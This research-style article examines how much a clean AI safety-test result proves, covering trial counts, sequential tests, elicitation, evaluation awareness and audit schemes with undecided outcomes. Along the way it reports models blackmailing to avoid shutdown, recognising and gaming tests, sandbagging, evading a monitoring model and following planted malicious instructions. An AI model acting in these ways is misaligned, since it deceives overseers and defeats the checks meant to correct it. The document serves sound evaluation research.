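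Auditors can turn the formula round to find the number of trials they need. If τ (the Greek letter tau) is the largest ratio they would accept as sufficient evidence, then:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)], or roughly −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

Kaur derives τ from the costs of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Release is then the better choice if the odds of elevated risk, after the test, are no higher than 1/*L*. Those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so:

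τ = 1 / (*L* × prior odds)

A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. If the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated one, distinguishing the two hypotheses takes 915 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent.

The formula's weak point is the prior. If the same regulator began with odds of 1 to 100 that the model was dangerous, τ would equal 1 and the formula would permit release without testing. A developer confident in its own model could sincerely reach the same result. The formula is useful because it makes people state their assumptions about costs and prior risk, but it would constrain a release only if someone other than the developer set those assumptions.

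Kaur uses these calculations to build a "claims ladder", which matches each claim to the number of clean trials it requires. In the table below, each column heading gives the elevated rate that the developer wants to rule out, and the acceptable rate is half of it. False certification means that a system with the elevated rate still produces a clean result.

| Claim supported by a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
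|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of trials without harm supports the most modest claim, an upper confidence bound on the harm rate. A developer that runs AdvBench and sees no harm can always report an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174.

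Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven are large enough to keep false certification below 5 percent at a 1 percent harm rate, but none is large enough at a 0.1 percent rate. A model with a 0.1 percent harm rate would have a 59.4 percent chance of completing AdvBench without a harmful answer. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, would still miss such a model about 12 percent of the time.

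For rare enough harms, showing that a system is safe takes more trials than anyone can run. If developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials and want a clean result to halve the odds of elevated risk, Kaur puts the boundary of feasible testing at a harm rate of about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. If they want a clean result to cut the odds to a hundredth of their earlier value, the same formula puts the boundary at about one in 11,000. Below the boundary, no feasible benchmark can certify safety, and an auditor would have to rely on other evidence or write "undecided".

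Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because the real rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But an auditor can apply the formula without knowing the system's true rate, because the formula depends on the rate the auditor wants to rule out. For a catastrophic harm, that rate may well be very low. A model that gave harmful help once in 72,000 requests would give it about 14 times a day if it received a million such requests daily.

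Kaur's calculation also shows that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which qualifies the common view that one failure outweighs any number of clean trials. With 520 prompts, a clean result is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 0.13 percent, and one harmful answer is stronger below that. At an elevated rate of 1 percent, however, both results point towards safety. A system with that rate should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one raises the odds of acceptable risk over elevated risk about sevenfold. But if the claim is that the system *cannot* do something, a single reproduced success disproves it whatever the rate.

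Better methods can provide more evidence than larger samples. Suppose a campaign by skilled attackers would elicit harmful behavior from a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with an elevated rate of 0.1 percent. The 90 percent figure has to come from testing the method on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If an attacker sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, they count as one trial.

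### When the right answer is to keep testing

An auditor who fixes the number of trials in advance may learn the answer early and waste the remaining trials, or finish without an answer. The statistician Abraham Wald pioneered an alternative for factory quality control, in which inspectors weigh the evidence after every item and stop once it is strong enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes how evaluators can use this idea for language models.

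In Wald's sequential test, an undecided result means that testing continues. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, with about a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. The auditor keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which starts at zero. Each clean trial lowers the score by about 0.009, and each harmful result raises it by about 2.3. The auditor stops and accepts the lower rate if the score falls to −2.94, or the higher rate if it rises to +2.94. Any score between those limits is undecided.

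A system with no harmful results reaches the lower line after 326 trials. One harmful result adds about 254 clean trials, and two within the first 185 trials take the score over the upper line. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the test ends after roughly 400 trials on average, compared with the 628 that a fixed test needs to keep both risks below 5 percent. This reduction is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that sequential testing needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

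Crossing the upper line means that the results fit a 1 percent rate much better than a 0.1 percent rate, but the true rate could still be 0.6 percent. To call the system "shown unsafe" against a 1 percent threshold, the auditor would need a separate test of whether the rate is above 1 percent. If the money runs out while the score is between the lines, the auditor should report the result as "undecided" and give the score, so that a later auditor can see which rate fit the results better.

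Repeated checking is valid only with methods designed for it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result, even when there is nothing to find. The paper's procedure remains valid however often the auditor looks, and lets the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results.

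Zhou and colleagues run two opposed tests side by side. The first assumes that the system performs acceptably for every sizeable group of inputs, and the system fails the audit if the auditor can reject that assumption. The second assumes that the auditor's search will eventually find a group with poor performance, and the system passes if the auditor can reject that. If the auditor can reject neither, the audit is inconclusive. They also prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has tested a number of cases set in advance, whereas the audit can end in a failure at any time.

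Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, above the required 83 percent, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. An auditor that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weak categories and detected the problem. In a separate simulation, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof of robustness, when it shows only that this particular search didn't find a weakness.

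Developers often repair the failures they find, but they still worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The classic estimate is the share of observations that belong to a kind seen only once. If 10 sessions in 1,000 each revealed a kind of failure seen in no other session, about 1 percent of future sessions should reveal another new kind. The paper replaces this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid under repeated checking, and the developer tests until the bound drops below a preset threshold. The bound covers only new kinds of failure, so an auditor would still need to know how often the known ones occur and whether the repairs work.

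### When trials are not independent

These sample sizes assume that the trials are independent. Prompts in a benchmark often come from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family. The auditor divides the number of prompts by this figure to get a rough effective sample size.

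With 25 prompts per family and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts therefore provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound from a clean result rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 1.9 percent. The verdict on a model that seemed to be shown safe at a 1 percent threshold becomes undecided. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends calculating published bounds from a statistical model of the clustering.

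Published reports rarely allow readers to make such an adjustment. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the rate that matters most to users.

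Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Across the nine, only one result came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the reports described how far the trials depended on one another. The review predates the system cards of 2026, but it shows how little data an outside auditor would have had at the time for calculating any of the bounds above.

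Repeating one task and trying many tasks also give different kinds of information. In Khurdi's experiments, across 13 pairings of a model and a task that produced damage, a single run was clean 80 percent of the time on average. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task that required approval for a change. An auditor would need to run that task about 18 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage. A benchmark that runs each of 300 tasks once could easily miss it, but running that task 300 times would leave the other 299 untested.

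For tasks with several steps, what a clean result means depends on what happens after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test in which AI agents attempted each of four stages of a task ten times. Every attempt started from a prepared position, and all 40 failed. The paper calculated how many attempts an agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

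If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to complete four stages in a row, and the 40 failures cover at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after each stage, a mistake wastes only one attempt, and the same 40 failures cover only 10 attempts. These figures assume that results from prepared positions carry over to real use and that the agent does not improve as it goes along. An auditor with a clean record of this kind could therefore correctly write "shown safe" for a service that resets after every error and "undecided" for one that saves the agent's work.

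Sequential tests need similar assumptions. Their stopping rules can become unreliable if the evaluator chooses later items based on earlier results or if the model's behaviour changes during testing, according to *Knowing When to Stop*. The procedure from Zhou and colleagues allows for adaptive choices, unlike an ordinary sequential test.

### Why the threshold must come first

An auditor who chose the threshold after seeing a clean result could always find one that the system passes. For example, 100 clean trials would pass at 3 percent but not at 2 percent. The 5 percent limit on mistaken clearances therefore applies only if the auditor would have used the same threshold whatever the results.

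The definition of harm must also be fixed. Kaur notes that the harm rate depends partly on the scoring rule, and a judge who counts borderline answers as harmful will find more harm in the same transcripts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that an evaluator who sees results before choosing which stages to test, how often to test them or what counts as acceptance needs a different calculation.

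A rule written in advance can still be ambiguous. Before collecting the main data, Khurdi set the criterion that a "pooled" single run should miss damage more than half the time across the pairings that produced damage. The miss rate is 57.5 percent if each pairing counts equally, which meets the criterion, but 49.4 percent if pairings are weighted by the damage they produced, which does not. Khurdi reported both figures and explained the ambiguity. An audit plan can avoid this problem by giving the exact formula for the verdict, which the auditor can test on invented results before the first real trial.

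## When does a clean test result say little about safety?

More trials reduce the role of chance, but they cannot correct a fault that affects every trial. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a one in five chance that a fault would make a test miss a dangerous capability in every trial. A dangerous model would produce a clean result at least one time in five, so a clean result can lower the odds of danger by no more than a factor of five. An auditor who started at even odds would still have to put the chance of danger at about 17 percent or more, whether the test had 300 trials or 3 million.

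### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Running the original test thousands more times would only have measured the 5 percent more precisely.

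In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart use this example to support their view that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A failure may only mean that the testers lacked the right scaffold, training or prompt, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be. They add that a model with some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from information it receives along the way. Statistical upper confidence bounds don't remove this problem, because they limit only how often the model would succeed under the same test conditions.

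The size of the problem varies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best scaffolds from outside developers raised success rates on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 percent in late 2024. That gain has since shrunk, but the institute could not say why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may have become too easy, or developers may not yet have built the best scaffolds for those models.

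Testers sometimes notice weak elicitation. For its February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection before release and still succeed after release. It found the model "clearly under-elicited", enough to undermine its confidence in the results, and it had no other test of that ability ready. The result was undecided, although Anthropic did not use that word.

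### Tests without a positive control

An auditor can measure how often a test detects a capability by running it on a model known to have that capability. The auditor also needs to know how often the test flags an acceptable model. Kaur combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination, which determines how much evidence a clean result provides.

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. An unsafe model then has a 10 percent chance of a clean run and an acceptable model has a 90 percent chance, so a clean run is nine times as likely to come from an acceptable model. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

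log₂(0.90 / 0.10) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

If a test flags 90 percent of safe models and 90 percent of unsafe ones, either kind has a 10 percent chance of a clean run. The likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the auditor learns nothing about safety from clean results, however many times they run the test.

| Unsafe models flagged | Acceptable models flagged | Evidence from one clean run | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
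|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

All three tests have the same success rate against unsafe models, so readers can't tell them apart if developers publish only that rate. Five independent clean runs of the middle-row test provide 2.92 bits, less than a single clean run of the top-row test.

Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect them. It is harder to measure how often the tests wrongly flag acceptable models, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Even an upper limit on that rate, however, lets auditors calculate the minimum evidence a clean run provides.

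Missing controls have caused disputes over tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AI Security Institute researchers complained that many such tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off its other options until the harmful one looked best. That is a reasonable way to learn what a model might do under pressure, but if a scenario pushes nearly every model into misbehaviour, neither a pass nor a failure is much evidence about a particular model. The institute's researchers did not criticise the whole field, and they credited a December 2024 study with a strong control condition.

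Anthropic has tried positive controls on its auditing tools by building deliberately misaligned models. The scores alone did not separate some dangerously misaligned models from ordinary ones that were merely erratic, so people had to read the transcripts. Without this exercise, the auditors might have trusted a clean set of scores too much. A deliberately built model may still be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident, so a detection rate measured this way could be too high.

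### Test prompts unlike real use

Suppose a model always responds harmfully to one kind of request, which makes up 1 percent of real use but never appears in the test. Every test result will be clean, yet the model will do harm in 1 percent of real conversations. A clean result therefore puts no limit on harm in real use unless the auditor can justify an assumption that links the test prompts to what users ask.

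Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because their designers meant to imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check how well the benchmarks represent them, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

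A test that uses only direct requests in a chat window can miss weaknesses that appear with other kinds of requests or in other settings, however many requests it includes. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions on making controlled substances, but it occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. In a small pilot, Anthropic also let the model operate a computer through its graphical interface and found kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its alignment training probably works less well in that setting.

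### Models that recognise a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, a clean result may describe only its behaviour in tests.

This concern led Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for scheming and related risks, to give no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. According to the summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious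 misalignment, the report would have been true, but many readers would have taken it for a pass.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model over three working days and did report a finding. It saw no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11 percent for each of two earlier Claude models. But when the institute asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, more often than either predecessor, so it may recognise tests without mentioning them. The institute warned that this ability complicated its result, because the model might act differently given a real opportunity for sabotage.

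Apollo had the same problem again with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reported in September that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did, and that Apollo concluded its tests were of limited use as a result. OpenAI had a clean result for the same model. When it gave Astra difficult or impossible tasks, the model never went beyond the authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards. Apollo's conclusion was about its own tests, so it does not refute OpenAI's result, but readers would still need to know how often Astra recognised OpenAI's test.

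Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near American levels.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment, done in a couple of days, that added one line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

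*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model thought that refusing might be the correct answer, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which adding or removing a model's stated suspicions had at most small effects on its answers.

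An auditor therefore needs to know how much awareness changes behaviour, as well as how common it is. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

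How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens a clean result also depends on whether it recognises them at random. Suppose a model recognises a random 43 percent of 300 trials and always behaves well in those. The other 171 trials still count, and if they are clean, the upper confidence bound on the harm rate rises from about 1 percent to 1.7 percent. More trials would fix that. But if the model recognises every realistic opportunity for serious harm as a test, all 300 results would reflect a single decision to behave. Kaur similarly argues that when a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, further trials provide more evidence about that strategy but none about what lies behind it.

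Training can make clean test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The paper proposes an audit protocol that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. An auditor might write that a model behaved safely in tests it could recognise, and leave its behaviour elsewhere undecided.

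A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. These tasks were not tests of dangerous capabilities, but the finding means an auditor cannot assume that a model's test results show the best it can do.

### How far testers can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart's argument still allows for some upper bounds on misuse. To estimate the most that attackers could do with a model, testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of it, and don't have to discover everything it could ever do. Developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as a version without safety training, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if attackers steal the model's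 weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the developer publishes them.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show what such access can add. The company compared versions from different stages of training on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later version did clearly worse than an earlier one. On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later versions scored badly because they refused. A version without the safety training did not refuse and scored highly, so the low scores did not measure the model's ability. On two other weapons-related tasks, scores fell without many refusals. Anthropic thought the cause was probably harmless but did not fully understand it.

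Testers can also make a task easier than it would be in practice. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model that was monitoring it. It succeeded 18 percent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46 percent when Anthropic gave it a private scratchpad for planning. The company treats the higher figure as an approximate upper bound on performance in this test. That bound depends on the chosen tasks and monitor, but it is more informative than the 18 percent alone.

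Testers with access to a model's internals can check whether its awareness of being tested is affecting the results. Anthropic recorded Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one recording from the other. This gave patterns associated with evaluation awareness, and researchers then suppressed these patterns during an audit. Suppressing one of four patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate higher than Opus 4.5's but lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing the other three patterns or a set of random controls had much smaller effects.

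Anthropic inferred that the model might help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in its tests. It also offered a more reassuring explanation. The model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, in which case the same caution would apply in real use. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but it gives an auditor a rough idea of how much worse the behaviour might be outside tests.

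The UK AI Security Institute tested ways to detect sandbagging on models it had instructed to underperform deliberately, a form of positive control. Probes that read a small model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but they were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, perhaps because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. This clean result doesn't rule out sandbagging, because the search would miss a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

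Fine-tuning works best when testers already know what a successful answer looks like. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can train a model on known security flaws but have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented. They are also more pessimistic about models that act on their own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. An auditor might therefore be able to call a model "shown safe" against amateur attackers who use the public product, but leave the risk from the model's own actions undecided.

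### When a finding about one part stands for the whole

A clean audit result at one setting does not show that the same model is safe at another, so an accurate audit can still mislead people who use the model with different settings. Opus 4.6, for example, became more likely to comply with harmful requests when testers turned off its extended reasoning and set its effort level to low.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor, or a reader of the audit, treats a true finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

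Configuration drift occurs when the deployed system differs from the one the auditors examined, or changes after they leave. A company can alter the system prompt, filters, tools, memory or monitoring without touching the model's weights. It may also send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. If the company changes its filters after the audit, the test results don't cover the new ones.

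Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. AI companies also run research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. This would help auditors see systems they otherwise couldn't, but they would still have to decide which ones to examine.

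The third error, non-compositional safety, is assuming that safe components make a safe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to the same harm inside an agent that links many tool calls over a long task. Auditors who test the model and the controls separately could also make the opposite mistake and judge a company less safe than it is, because strong controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

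The last error is boundary mismatch, in which strong security around a public product hides weak security elsewhere in the company. A company might limit how often people can use its model and monitor for abuse, yet store the weights on poorly protected computers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who examined only the public product could rate its safeguards against misuse "shown safe", but should mark the security of the weights "not tested".

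## Which AI audit schemes already allow an undecided result?

At least five schemes published in 2026 let an auditor or tester report that the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers have tried three of them on real AI systems, and the other two are only proposals.

Two of the schemes deal with the safety of AI systems in use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding whether an organisation may deploy an AI system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. *AgentS4D* tests whether AI agents doing office work follow malicious instructions that researchers planted in files, web pages, tools and other material.

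The other three have different purposes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to grade how well an organisation has designed, built and run an AI system. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discovery Certification Protocol, which audits claims that an AI research agent achieved a result through its own experiments. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) audits record systems instead of AI models, checking whether the software follows its stated rule for when two records refer to the same thing.

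| Scheme | Possible results | What researchers have tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| R-BED (Srivastava) | Supported, refuted, unresolved, not applicable | An invented customer-service agent |
| *AgentS4D* | Safe, unsafe, inconclusive | 6,560 runs of real agents facing simulated attacks |
| Third-party assurance (Kim and colleagues) | Four grades, the lowest for inadequate access | A document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool |
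| Discovery Certification Protocol (Ning and colleagues) | Pass, refuted, inconclusive, not evaluated | Research agents working on real and simulated problems |
| Operational identity audit (Case) | Pass, fail, indeterminate | Small worked examples |

Some of the trials were small or were not independent. Ning and colleagues ran their own audits and issued no formal certificates, which would require review by an independent authority. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about a document-tagging tool that a private firm had already withdrawn, and seven about a housing-assistance tool that a public agency was still testing. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

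Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about R-BED. One of them, which matters for any third outcome, is that the rules would block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many that the experts would accept.

### What makes a result undecided?

The simplest cause is a shortage of trials. Srivastava's invented customer-service agent can issue refunds, and the fictional company wants to know whether its safeguards block refunds above a set limit. It will accept that claim only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is no more than 10 percent. Testers try 25 times to force through an oversized refund and never succeed, but the bound is 13.7 percent, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds an independent check on its server, and a separate team tries 60 times without success. The bound falls to 6.0 percent and the claim becomes supported. (Srivastava uses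 two-sided intervals, which give slightly higher upper bounds than one-sided ones.)

AgentS4D judges each run separately, so the number of trials doesn't affect the verdict. A run is inconclusive if its records show no unsafe act but are too incomplete to support a verdict of "safe". The researchers call this check the evidence-integrity gate. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, 1,971 were safe and 128, about 2 percent, were inconclusive. In 97 of the inconclusive runs, the agent's output files failed to export. The rest involved failed agent turns, unavailable tools or missing session records.

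The 2 percent figure may understate the share of undecided runs. In 543 of the safe runs, the researchers could not confirm that the agent had encountered the attack, and in most of those it had bypassed the material containing it. It is fair to call these runs safe, but they are little evidence that the agent would resist the attack if it encountered it. If the question is whether agents resist attacks, the undecided share rises to about 10 percent.

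Auditors using the Discovery Certification Protocol must give a reason for every inconclusive result, either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty". Two of the audits by Ning and colleagues were inconclusive, one for each reason. In both, agents had to work out how different settings affected the accuracy of a prediction program, using data on yachts in one audit and radar signals in the other. To test whether taking measurements helped, the researchers ran 30 pairs of agents in each audit, giving one agent in each pair real measurements and the other an empty reply. Of the 30 agents given measurements in each audit, 9 reached the target in the yacht audit and 16 in the radar audit, while none of the agents given empty replies reached it in either.

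The measurements seem to have helped, but neither audit met the standard that the researchers had set in advance. The lower confidence bound on the improvement had to reach 30 percentage points, but it was −7.8 points for the yachts and 9.4 for the radar signals. A separate check had to show that the success rates after two kinds of uninformative reply differed by no more than 10 points. Some protected data changed during the yacht check, which made that audit incomplete. The radar check ran properly but was inconclusive because of statistical uncertainty, as the plausible difference ranged from −9.5 to +12.9 points, which extends past the 10-point limit.

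This distinction is useful because an incomplete audit needs a repaired procedure, while statistical uncertainty calls for more data. But the yacht audit had a second problem that its stated reason leaves out. Even if the protected data had stayed intact, the main comparison would have fallen well short of 30 points. An auditor should list every reason for an undecided result, because a developer who is told only one may fix it and expect to pass.

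Good scores can also be inconclusive. In a development run, Ning and colleagues made only two attempts at each comparison and got a perfect score on the main task. But the control runs could establish only that the procedure worked at least 7 percent of the time, so the audit was incomplete.

A company can cause an undecided result by withholding information. The lowest grade from Kim and colleagues covers cases where the assessors had too little access to do their work. Case's audit is indeterminate if the company has not disclosed the parts of its software that control how records are treated. Under R-BED, a claim can also become unresolved again if a major change to the model invalidates the tests behind it.

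Of the five schemes, only the Discovery Certification Protocol has a label for tests that nobody ran. Srivastava calls a claim unresolved even when there is no evidence about it, and Case gives an indeterminate result the same standing as no examination. Grouping these cases together is reasonable if the only question is whether to rely on the system, but it hides whether a risk was tested without a clear result or never tested.

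### What follows from an undecided result?

R-BED has the most detailed rules. Under them, an organisation keeps separate records of its test results, the status of each claim and its decision about the system. It can deploy or restrict the system, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix the problem or stop.

A refuted claim of any importance rules out full deployment. An unresolved claim rules it out only if it concerns a severe or irreversible harm, or something the organisation has prohibited outright. By default, an organisation may therefore deploy a system while a claim about a minor, reversible harm is still unresolved. It must judge the stakes of each claim as if its safeguards did not exist, so it cannot avoid the stricter rule by adding a safeguard.

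An organisation may still allow restricted use while a serious claim is unresolved. It must state the scope, scale, duration and users, name a safeguard outside the model that prevents the harm from reaching people, and have evidence that the safeguard works. Releasing a system to 5 percent of users would put fewer people at risk, but Srivastava does not accept this as protection for those who remain exposed.

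In the refund example, the company may run a 30-day pilot on 5 percent of customer requests because tested checks on its server block oversized refunds and keep customers' data apart. It is not allowed to deploy the agent fully, because it has no realistic evidence for its claim that the agent will never complete an unauthorised refund. A pilot could supply some of that evidence, but no number of trials without an unauthorised refund can bring the upper confidence bound on their rate down to zero. A regulator that adopted this rule would have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to support "never", or the result could stay undecided forever.

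The other schemes attach lighter consequences to an undecided result. Case says that an indeterminate result gives no support to a claim of conformance. Privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent a full examination, and combining "indeterminate" with "pass" would let a system that nobody can examine appear to comply. Under the Discovery Certification Protocol, auditors set a limit on the total risk of error before they begin, and every audit they start uses up part of it, even if they never finish. A developer who abandons an unpromising audit and starts again therefore has less of that limit left.

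Kim and colleagues rank inadequate access below a known failure to meet basic industry expectations. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, since even a poor system gets a better grade if its developer lets the assessors in. But the scale combines the quality of the system with the quality of the evidence, so a system with the lowest grade could be excellent, and a buyer who read the grades as a ranking of systems would be misled.

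The proposal that auditors draw adverse inferences goes further, because it treats an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often companies with dangerous systems refuse than companies with safe ones. If companies with dangerous systems refuse 60 percent of the time and companies with safe ones refuse 20 percent of the time, a refusal triples the odds of danger, raising a 50 percent chance to 75 percent. If companies with safe systems refuse just as often, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal is no evidence of danger.

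A regulator could strengthen the inference by offering secure ways to share confidential material, which would give honest companies fewer reasons to refuse. Even so, a refusal can't show that a particular risk exceeds a particular threshold, so the risk remains "not tested". The regulator can still withhold permission because of the refusal without calling the system "shown unsafe".

### How does one undecided part affect the whole?

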